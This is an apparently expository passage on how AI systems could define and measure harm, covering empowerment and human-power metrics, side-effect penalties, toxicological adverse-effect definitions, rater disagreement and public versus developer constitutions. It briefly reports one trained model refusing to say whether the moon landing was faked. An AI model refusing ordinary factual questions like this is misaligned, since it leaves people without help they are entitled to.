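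Looking further ahead solves some of these cases. A gambler who asks a casino to bar him has fewer options tonight, but he may have more next year because he still has his savings. It doesn't help with a monk who gives up property and marriage for life, because he never gets those options back and doesn't want them.

Empowerment is also not neutral between theories of welfare. The contentment drug is harmful by this measure because people who can't follow a conversation have less influence over their future, and the measure leaves out the pleasure that a hedonist would care about.

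Researchers must also choose which options to count as different. The door calculation counted C and D as one option because they lead to the same place, but someone who enjoys the walk through D would count them separately. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) therefore requires researchers who compare the empowerment of different systems to report how finely they distinguish outcomes and to use the same level of detail throughout.

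*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that empowerment can go badly wrong when most outcomes are trivial. In its example, a robot can give a person either a board of seven switches that control nothing useful or an interface that lets the person reach any of four goals. The person has three steps. With the board, they can flip one switch or do nothing at each step, which makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 histories, or 9 bits. With the interface, they can reach one of the four goals at the first, second or third step, or reach none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.70 bits. A robot that maximised empowerment would therefore provide the useless switches.

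The alternative they examine is a measure by Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham. It starts from a list of goals and estimates, for each goal g, the probability C(g) that the person would reach it if they tried:

power = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ

The exponent ζ is greater than 1, so one goal that the person can reach reliably adds more to the score than two goals with half the chance each. The interface now scores log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The board gets the lowest possible score because the person can reach none of the four goals.

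But this result depends on which goals are on the list. Suppose we add a goal for every new arrangement of the seven switches. In three steps the person can reach 63 of these with the board and none with the interface, so the board scores higher again. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) aims to cover any condition that a person might desire, which avoids favouring particular goals. A person might conceivably desire any arrangement of the switches. Leaving those arrangements out is sensible, but only because we know that hardly anyone cares about them.

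Where people's actions are mostly routine, an assistant may be able to preserve their choices without such a list. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a method for training coding assistants to write the parts of a program that a language model finds predictable and leave the rest to the programmer. This is meant to let the programmer concentrate on the important design decisions. Someone has to decide how predictable text must be for the assistant to write it, but a bad choice would usually do little damage because the programmer can delete what the assistant writes.

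### Power over others

Increasing one person's options can reduce another's. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed a simulated user, a bystander and an assistant in small grids with walls and movable boxes. The assistant learned to help only the user. They counted the bystander as disempowered if its effective empowerment was lower than with an assistant that acted at random.

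| What the assistant could do | Layouts with a disempowered bystander, when the assistant maximised the user's empowerment | The same, when the assistant inferred the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Each figure comes from 100 layouts. An assistant with more powerful actions did not always do more damage. When the assistant could freeze the bystander, maximising empowerment was much safer than inferring goals. Yang and colleagues suggest this is because the empowerment calculation already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, whereas the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference. In one layout, the bystander began trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because freeing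 the bystander would not have helped the user.

The obvious correction is to add the bystander's empowerment to the user's. In 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, this change raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% and made no significant difference in the others. It also significantly reduced the user's rewards. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight, but note that there is "no ground truth" about whom to prioritise. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes a formula for combining the power of many people over time, which requires deciding what counts as a fair combination.

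A sum of this kind also counts power over people like any other power. Suppose a jealous husband becomes able to track his wife's phone. He can now bring about outcomes he couldn't before, and if she behaves as she always did, her empowerment may hardly change. A system would need a way to identify kinds of control that are wrong even when the total goes up.

Empowerment is a better stand-in for harm than survival. It captures imprisonment, paralysis and the theft of half a lottery winner's money, because each reduces what the person can do. It is a poor guide to suffering, because it counts pain only when pain limits what someone can do. Using it still requires value judgements about which outcomes to include, what period to cover and how to weight different people. These choices are easier to inspect than a complete theory of welfare, but they can change the result just as much.

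### Keeping track of every impact

Measuring a system's effects on the world might avoid the need to measure anything about people. Some writers on AI alignment have proposed that a system should minimise all of its side effects and check any that remain with a human operator. "Side effect" is much simpler to define than "bad side effect", which depends on everything that people care about, and it covers the bad effects along with many harmless ones. Similarly, "every possible book" briefly describes an enormous library, while describing one particular book may take hundreds of pages.

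For the cancer treatments that raise thyroid-stimulating hormone or serotonin, the system would report those increases and let the operator judge them. The operator would only have to judge the changes that a particular drug causes, which is much easier than forming a general theory of which changes are bad.

A drug changes countless things, from the motion of every molecule in the blood to the lives of everyone a cured patient later meets. An operator can't check all of these changes, so the system must group them into a manageable number of variables and decide which to report first. A complete list that began with the molecules would be useless. To put serotonin near the top, the system needs some information about what people care about, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

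### Reachability and attainable utility

Two formal measures of impact replace the long list of changes with a single number. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, measure which states of the world a system can no longer reach. *Attainable utility preservation*, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019), measures changes in how well the system could pursue a set of other goals. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review, shows that both have the same general form:

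impact = Σ w_g f(V_g(baseline) − V_g(now))

V_g is how well the system could achieve goal g from a given state, w_g is the weight of that goal, and the baseline is the state we compare the present one to. In relative reachability, each possible state has its own goal, which is to reach that state. All the goals have equal weight, and f counts losses but ignores gains. In attainable utility preservation, the designer supplies the goals and f counts both losses and gains.

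Suppose a robot carrying coffee can take a short route, which would break a vase, or a longer one. The robot can be in either of two rooms and the vase can be whole or broken, which gives four states. If the robot does nothing, it can still reach all four. If it breaks the vase, it can never reach the two states in which the vase is whole, so the relative reachability penalty is 2/4, or 0.5. The longer route has no penalty, if we ignore the delay, so the robot avoids breaking the vase even though no one told it about vases.

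Even with equal weights, the penalty depends on how the designer describes the world. If the description records only whether a leaf is whole or crushed and whether a person is alive or dead, crushing the leaf and killing the person each make half of the states unreachable, so each has a penalty of 0.5. If the description also distinguishes nine conditions of a living person, but only one of a dead person, killing the person makes nine-tenths of the states unreachable and the penalty rises to 0.9. The designer has in effect made the person more important by describing people in more detail than leaves. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people often value some states much more than others, and suggest adding weights to reflect this.

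The choice of baseline also causes problems, as it does in definitions of harm. If a robot compares the present with the moment it was switched on, other people's actions count as impact, so it may stop someone from eating a sandwich to preserve the sandwich. Krakovna and colleagues call this *interference*. If the robot instead compares the present with what would have happened had it never acted, it has a reason to undo its own good work, which is called *offsetting*. For example, a robot that had saved a dying patient could reduce its impact by letting the patient die later.

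Krakovna and colleagues compare each action with doing nothing at that moment. This goes wrong when doing nothing is dangerous. For a self-driving car taking a bend at speed, doing nothing might mean leaving the steering wheel alone. The baseline would then include a crash, so the car would incur no penalty for causing one. The designer has to specify a safer kind of inaction, such as pulling over, and deciding what is safe is part of the original problem.

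### Random goals

In attainable utility preservation, the designer must also supply the auxiliary goals. Suppose the coffee robot has three: reaching the window, watering a plant and filling the vase. After doing nothing, it could achieve values of 10, 8 and 6 on these goals. After taking the short route, it could achieve 10, 8 and 0. The total change is 6, and dividing by the original total of 24 gives 0.25. The robot multiplies this by λ, a number the designer chooses to make it more or less cautious. If the short route is worth 1 unit of reward more than the long one, the robot will spare the vase only when λ is greater than 4. If the designer had left out the goal of filling the vase, the robot would break the vase whatever the value of λ.

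A designer may not have to think of everything worth protecting. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that randomly generated goals led systems to avoid side effects in simple environments, even though such goals contain no information about what the designers wanted. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020) found that a single random goal was enough to avoid many side effects in more complicated simulations. This is probably because breaking things or blocking paths makes many goals harder to achieve, so preserving the ability to pursue almost any one of them helps preserve the ability to pursue the others.

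This is the best evidence that a proxy can reduce how much a designer has to specify about values. But it concerns the system's own abilities, which aren't the same as people's. A hospital robot that tells a patient's neighbours about her diagnosis harms her, yet it can fetch and carry as well as before. Yang and colleagues similarly object that an assistant can take away a bystander's influence without changing which states of the world are reachable.

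The method also leaves some settings to judgement. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) points out that the original version gives no principled way to choose λ for a given level of safety and no guarantee of how often the system will violate it. A system with a very high λ would do almost nothing, which could be harmful in a hospital.

### Where the measures disagree

The proxies often give different results for the same cases. In the last column below, all states have equal weight and the description of the world includes the changes in question.

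| Case | Survival over a year | Empowerment | Relative reachability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethal dose of cyanide | Loss | Loss | Loss |
| Scald that hurts for a week | No loss | Loss only while it limits what the person can do | No loss, because it heals |
| Theft of half of someone's lottery winnings | Probably no loss | Loss | No loss if the thief could return the money |
| Vaccination against a dangerous disease | Gain | Gain | Loss, because it permanently changes the body |
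| Contentment drug | No loss | Loss | Loss, because its effects are permanent |

Survival, empowerment and relative reachability can all identify cyanide as a poison. Survival is the simplest of the three, and it also works for food if food means whatever prevents starvation. Empowerment is better for poisons that disable people without killing them. Relative reachability can't reliably separate medicines from poisons, since a cure can change the body as permanently as an injury. It is more useful for safety, because avoiding irreversible changes is a sensible precaution when a system has no information about which changes matter. A false alarm about a vaccine does little harm if the system only has to ask a doctor, but it does a great deal if the system stops all vaccination.

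None of the three proxies captures harm adequately. The scald shows this most clearly, because nearly everyone thinks pain is bad in itself, and neither survival nor reachability measures it. Designers could add a measure of pain and combine all the proxies, but they would then have to decide how much weight to give each. A patient who accepts a one-in-a-thousand risk of dying in surgery so that she can walk again trades some chance of survival for a greater ability to act. Another patient with the same condition and odds might refuse, and no measurement of survival or empowerment would show that either had chosen wrongly.

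## Who should choose the effects, and for whom?

A patient can decide for herself how much risk to accept for the chance of walking again, but a government that limits a chemical in food has to decide how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf. Toxicologists and regulators have therefore had to write down which changes in the body count as harmful.

The *IRIS Glossary*, from the US Environmental Protection Agency's programme for assessing chemicals, defines an *adverse effect* as a chemical change, loss of function or damage to tissue that affects how the whole organism performs or makes it less able to cope with further stress. *A path forward in the debate over health impacts* sets this beside a similar international definition from the OECD and the International Programme on Chemical Safety, led by the World Health Organization. That definition covers changes in an organism's form, growth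 or lifespan, among other things, if they impair its ability to function or make it more vulnerable to other dangers.

Both definitions separate harm from mere change, because bodies respond to chemicals all the time and some responses help. TERA's *ITER Definitions*, a glossary for risk assessors, gives the example of liver cells that grow more of a certain internal membrane. This effect is *adaptive*, meaning beneficial, only if the liver's processing makes the chemical less toxic, which a microscope alone can't show.

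Neither definition mentions what anyone wants, but both contain value judgements. Read literally, the international definition classes the intended effect of a contraceptive pill as adverse. The EPA's definition counts pain as adverse only if it affects performance or resilience.

### From an effect to a safe dose

To set a limit, toxicologists choose an *endpoint*, a measurable sign of an effect, such as the weight of an organ. They look for the *critical effect*, the first adverse effect (or known forerunner of one) to appear in the most sensitive species as the dose rises. They may then use the highest dose at which exposed animals do no worse than unexposed ones, or estimate the dose that raises the rate of the adverse effect by a fixed amount, usually 5 to 10%.

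The EPA's *reference dose* is an estimate of how much of a substance people, including sensitive groups, can swallow every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. The EPA warns that the estimate may be uncertain by a factor of about ten. Assessors usually calculate it by dividing a dose from animal studies by safety factors. If 50 milligrams per kilogram a day did rats no harm, they might divide by ten in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by ten again in case some people are more sensitive than others, which gives a limit of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram a day.

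Even describing a risk involves a choice of baseline. The EPA's glossary imagines a condition that affects 80% of people without a chemical and 90% with it. The *additional risk* is the difference, 10 percentage points. The *extra risk* considers only the 20% who would otherwise have stayed well:

(0.9 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.5

A public notice could therefore say either that the chemical affects one person in ten or that it affects half of those who would otherwise have avoided the condition. The second statement also assumes that the chemical protects nobody from the condition, and the two rates aren't enough to establish that.

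### A dispute over immune cells

Manufacturers have long used bisphenol A in can linings and plastic food containers. In 2023 the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) cut the amount it considers tolerable by a factor of 20,000, as *European Medicines Agency Conflicts With the European Food Safety Authority* (2023) recounts. The limit fell from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms per kilogram of body weight a day.

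EFSA's endpoint came from mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A while pregnant and nursing. These mice had a higher percentage of Th17 cells, which take part in immune responses, in their spleens. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) objected that there was no evidence that the increase harmed the mice, and doubted that the result mattered for people. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) also disagreed with EFSA, complaining that no study in animals or humans had demonstrated a causal link (Medical Xpress, 2023).

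A joint document by EFSA and EMA lists the definition of an adverse effect as their first point of disagreement. According to the UK's Committee on Toxicity, they also disagreed about how much evidence is needed to link an intermediate change in animals, such as a shift in cell numbers, to an adverse effect in people.

Further experiments could show whether mice with more Th17 cells fall ill more often. Until then, regulators have to decide how strict a limit to set, at the risk of either allowing harm or imposing a needless restriction. As with raisins and dogs, two agencies can accept the same data and set different limits because they weigh these possible mistakes differently.

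### Four choices

Setting a limit on a chemical involves four choices, which people often make without distinguishing them. Instructing an AI system to avoid harm involves the same four choices.

| Choice | What a chemical regulator usually does | What someone else might do |
|---|---|---|
| Whose welfare counts | Includes everyone who is exposed | Include animals, or people not yet born |
| Which effects count | Counts loss of function and disease | Count pain, low mood or lost pleasure too |
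| What the baseline is | Compares with no exposure | Compare with the likeliest substitute |
| How to combine differences between people | Sets a limit that protects sensitive groups | Minimise the average harm, or let each person decide |

The rule for combining effects across people can matter as much as the choice of effect. In the imaginary trial, averaging over everyone almost hid the peanut protein's risk to the 2% with an allergy. A rule that protects sensitive groups would base the limit on the people with the allergy.

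LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, similarly argues that whether an AI system is aligned depends on whose values come first, how we make trade-offs and how we measure degrees of alignment. LaCroix proposes asking when misalignment tends to arise instead of which values are correct. One answer is that it arises when a system has the wrong objective. This approach is useful, but we can't recognise a wrong objective without knowing whom the system should serve.

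### Mixed claims

Nobody can test the claim "Bisphenol A harms people" without deciding what counts as harm. Alexandrova calls such statements *mixed claims* in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*. A mixed claim is an empirical hypothesis about a cause or a statistical relation in which the definition of at least one variable presupposes a value judgement, whether moral, political, aesthetic or about what is good for someone. One of her examples is "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being". "Cyanide stops the heart" would not be a mixed claim, because its terms can be defined without a value judgement.

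The value judgement limits what scientists can discover. Psychologists who measure well-being by asking people whether they are satisfied can never find that a constant complainer's life is going well. Measuring pleasant feelings instead rules out the same finding about a tortured artist who warmly endorses their own life.

Alexandrova identifies two dangers. Scientists may impose a standard of well-being that the people they study have good reason to reject, or they may fail to notice that they have chosen a standard at all. She reports that a British Treasury economist told a civil servant that "cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means". To guard against both dangers, she proposes three rules:

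- State the value judgements behind each measure, and acknowledge the alternatives.
- Check whether the finding holds whichever of the disputed standards one uses. If it does, nobody needs to settle the dispute.
- If it doesn't, put the choice of standard to a public deliberation that includes everyone concerned.

We can classify many poisons as harmful by checking whether different theories of well-being agree about their effects. Hedonists, desire theorists and list theorists can all call kidney failure a harm, because it usually brings pain, frustrates desires and cuts people off from things on any objective list. They can't all say the same of the contentment drug.

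Alexandrova's example of a finding that fails comes from a 2010 paper by Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton. They found that higher income improved people's opinion of their lives but not their day-to-day emotions, so the benefits of economic growth seemed to depend on the measure. But in 2023, Kahneman and two other researchers concluded that emotional well-being also keeps rising with income for most people. If they are right, the choice of measure matters less here than it seemed to, though the new data don't show which measure is correct.

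Peters (2020) objects in *Values in science* that mixed claims need no new account of objectivity, because scientists can write "if well-being is life satisfaction, then happiness does not always promote it". The condition states the standard openly without requiring anyone to accept it.

Alexandrova had considered and rejected this solution, which goes back to the philosopher Ernest Nagel. She argues that someone still has to choose which conditions to study, and that value judgements recur throughout the research, for example when researchers decide which kinds of parental involvement are healthy. She also thinks that leaving values to philosophers or voters wastes what scientists have learned. Psychologists believe that attachment is crucial to children partly because they know what institutions do to orphans. Peters replies that scientists can pick a definition simply because nobody has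 studied it yet, and that whoever decides about values can ask the psychologists.

Peters's solution seems good enough for a journal article, but it is less helpful to someone who has to act. Somebody then has to choose a standard and apply it unconditionally. A chemist labelling a bottle can't write "poison, if illness is bad", and a system that controls a patient's medication must either give the contentment drug or withhold it.

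### Experts and the people affected

Experts are the obvious people to choose the effects, because they know about some that other people can't see. No pregnant woman could have worked out from her own experience that thalidomide was dangerous. But knowing what a drug does to the body doesn't give a pharmacologist special authority on how much a patient should mind it.

*DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), from Google and two British universities, makes it possible to compare expert and lay judgements of what is unsafe. It covers 350 conversations in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something undesirable. The researchers recruited 123 American raters, balanced as far as possible by age, gender and ethnic group, and removed 19 for careless work. Each of the remaining 104 rated every conversation on 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation,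 politics and company policy. A single "yes" counted as a judgement that the conversation was unsafe.

The experts' label differed from the raters' majority verdict on 34% of the conversations. In 30% the experts said "unsafe" and the majority said "safe", and in 4% the reverse. The experts may have noticed real dangers that the raters missed. But they also wrote the guidelines for such ratings, and some questions asked whether the chatbot had endorsed a brand or taken a political side. Part of the gap could therefore reflect what a company wants to avoid, as with some of the labels in CatQA.

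The majority rule also contributes to the gap. Suppose that 40 of the 104 raters consider a conversation unsafe and the rest consider it safe. The conversation is then safe under a majority rule, but unsafe under a rule that lets a third of the raters veto it. Most datasets have only three to five raters per item. If three of these 104 raters were drawn at random, a majority of them would choose "unsafe" about one time in three, so the published label would depend partly on which raters were drawn. More raters would remove this element of chance, but someone would still have to decide whether 40 objections out of 104 are enough to label the conversation unsafe.

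Ethnic groups differed in how much their members agreed with each other, but the ranking depended on the measure. Latino raters agreed most by a standard measure of reliability, and White raters by two others. The study is good evidence that a single "correct" label conceals disagreement, but weaker evidence about why people disagree, because Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet separate sincere differences of opinion from mistakes and badly designed questions.

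The people affected by a decision have a different claim to making it. They know what living with a condition is like, and they are the ones harmed by mistakes. Alexandrova adds that governments and scientists can use measurements of well-being to dominate people, so giving those people a say is a sensible precaution even if they are sometimes wrong about what is good for them.

The people affected can be wrong, as Lonnie was about the milk, and infants, animals and future generations can't take part in the choice. Asking the people affected is also circular, because we need to know which effects count before we can say who is affected. For example, bisphenol A affects many unborn children if a shift in immune cells counts, but it may affect far fewer if only disease counts.

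### Deciding for oneself

If each person decided for themselves, nobody would have to combine different people's values. Someone who dreads pain could set a system to weigh pain heavily, and someone who enjoys vodka could turn off the system's warnings about it. Railton's account of how people learn from experience somewhat supports this approach, since it predicts that people usually judge their own interests better than outsiders do.

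Letting each person choose works best when the effects fall mainly on the person choosing and they can change their mind later. It works badly for a shared water supply, because neighbours can't get different amounts of a chemical from the same water. It is also a problem when someone wants to take the contentment drug for life, because the drug may remove their ability to reconsider.

A rule that people may choose freely as long as they don't harm others also needs a definition of harm to others. Your neighbour may say that your bonfire harms her because she hates the smell. The two of you can't settle the dispute if you each apply your own definition. People can therefore decide many questions about their own welfare for themselves, but only once a common rule establishes which questions those are.

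### What developers decide

Companies that build AI systems already make all four choices, whether or not they publish them. The practical case for this is that a developer knows what its system can do, can correct a mistake quickly and can't release a model that has no defaults. The case against is that a few people, whose employer profits from the product, set the standards for users in many countries.

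Two companies have published detailed rules. Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Under it, Claude should judge most possible harms case by case, weighing factors such as how likely, severe and reversible a harm is, how many people it affects, whether they have consented and how much difference Claude's help would make. The constitution forbids a few actions outright. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking, Claude should generally respect that person's choice.

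OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on ranking whose instructions take priority. OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of businesses that build on its models, then those of users. Some kinds of content are prohibited no matter who asks.

These rules directly affect the inputs to a formal definition of harm. Asking how much difference the model's help would make sets the baseline at what would happen without that help, so telling someone what any library book explains does little harm. Consent affects whose judgement counts. Both documents let the company decide which of its rules customers can change.

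Researchers often say less about these choices than the companies do. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values for *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*. They started from four influential papers, collected work from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept papers in which values were a central concern. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% treated preferences as a substitute for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the system should follow. They also describe a trend towards "alignment without humans", in which other language models replace human raters, often because people are slow or expensive.

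The percentages are approximate. Two of the researchers read each paper, and they agreed about 75% of the time on whether it defined value, but only 53% of the time on whether its account of values was "thin" or "thick" (set in a social context). The sample also ends in 2024. Still, papers so rarely name a group that errors of this size are unlikely to overturn that finding.

Smart and colleagues also criticise the use of utility functions, which 87% of the papers relied on in some form. They argue that this commits researchers to treating values as individual, unchanging and reducible to a single dimension. The criticism is fair when applied to training a model on anonymous choices between two answers, but less convincing for utility functions in general, since a utility function can give weight to friendship, justice and other people's lives. The main problem is that readers can't tell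 where the numbers come from when a paper doesn't identify its raters.

### Asking the public

If experts, developers and individuals each have too narrow a view, a representative group could discuss the question and decide. Alexandrova recommends something like this for measures of well-being, with a group made up of scholars, the researchers who collect the data, officials who will use the results and a sample of the people likely to be affected. Britain's Office for National Statistics ran a simpler consultation from 2010 to 2012. The resulting measures covered both feelings, such as life satisfaction, and outward conditions, such as life expectancy. Including as much as possible avoids arguments over what to measure, but people will still have to settle later how much each item matters.

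Constitutional AI is a training method in which a model's developers write principles and a model uses them to choose between possible answers. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to train a language model on principles from the public, and asked 1,002 American adults to help write them. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but it excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot studies without that filter had produced poor data.

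The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on each other's statements. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and requests that training couldn't fulfil, 275 statements remained. A program then divided the participants into two groups by how they voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by its *group-aware consensus*:

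GAC(s) = P(agree | group A, s) × P(agree | group B, s)

The multiplication stops a large group from outvoting a small one. Suppose group A is twice the size of group B. If 95% of A and 40% of B agree with a statement, 77% of all participants support it, but it scores only 0.38. A statement that 86% of each group supports scores 0.74. The researchers accepted statements that scored about 0.72 or higher, which gave them 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution at the time.

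*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but cautions that it is still a kind of majority rule. The score protects minorities that vote as a bloc, but it does little for people with a rare disability who vote like everyone else on most subjects. They never form a group of their own, so their objection to one statement barely changes its score. In this case, the public's constitution does include a request for answers that are accessible and adaptable to disabled people.

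About half of the ideas in the public constitution matched ideas in Anthropic's. The public constitution emphasised impartiality and accessibility more, and more often described good behaviour instead of prohibiting bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, so any systematic difference in behaviour should come from the principles.

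| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge and language (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness, rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Social bias | Lower on all nine dimensions | Higher on all nine dimensions |

The difference in helpfulness was not significant. The bias test asks a model questions without giving it enough information to answer them, and records whether it relies on stereotypes. On another rating, the models scored 0 and 22, a barely significant difference equivalent to the higher-scoring model winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call this rating harmlessness in one place and harmfulness in another, so it is unclear which model did better.

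The two models answered some questions differently. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public constitution explained the evidence that it was real, while the other refused to answer. The model with the public constitution also declined more often to give political opinions, which fits the public's wish for impartiality.

The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is less clear whether the model does what the public asked, because Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether it followed its principles. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet studied how closely such models follow specific principles.

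They also left the model to decide what to do when principles conflict. The participants mostly agreed, but they were voting on general statements, such as that an AI should be respectful. The DICES raters, who judged particular conversations, often disagreed. Even if everyone wants a chatbot to be both honest and kind, that doesn't settle what it should tell a dying patient who asks how long she has.

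The participants chose many of the effects, but the researchers chose the participants, the rule for combining votes and the wording of the final principles. In a longer deliberation, participants could consider trade-offs and hear from experts. This would cost more, and someone would still have to set the agenda.

### What more data could settle

None of the five candidates is well placed to make all four choices. Experts have the best claim to identify effects, but the people who will live with them have a better claim to weigh them. Individuals can decide for themselves when the consequences fall mostly on them, but a limit that applies to everyone needs a procedure that the losing side can accept. Developers still have to turn the result into rules that a system can follow, and if they publish those rules, other people can object.

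Data could help most with choosing the effects. Researchers can use it to find unnoticed effects, test whether a rise in Th17 cells leads to disease, and check whether rival measures of well-being give the same result. But data can't determine how many days of pain are as bad as losing a friendship.

Better data could show what would happen under each possible baseline. A trial might find that a substitute for bisphenol A is more dangerous, which would be a strong reason to compare the two before banning either. But a manufacturer could be held responsible for the harm compared with the substitute or compared with no packaging at all. The right comparison depends on what people may reasonably expect of the manufacturer, just as the default utility for an untipped waiter depended on local expectations.

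Evidence about nervous systems and behaviour could change our view of whose welfare counts, for instance by showing that an animal feels pain, but it wouldn't show how much that pain should count against a human being's. Researchers can use surveys to find out who gains, who loses and which rule for combining those gains and losses most people prefer. But adopting the most popular rule would already be a way of combining people's views, and a minority could reasonably object to it.

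Researchers could also compare the candidates themselves. They might find that experts foresee more injuries than citizens do, or that citizens on a panel understand the evidence better after a weekend of discussion. But to find out which group made better decisions overall, they would need someone to choose a measure of welfare.
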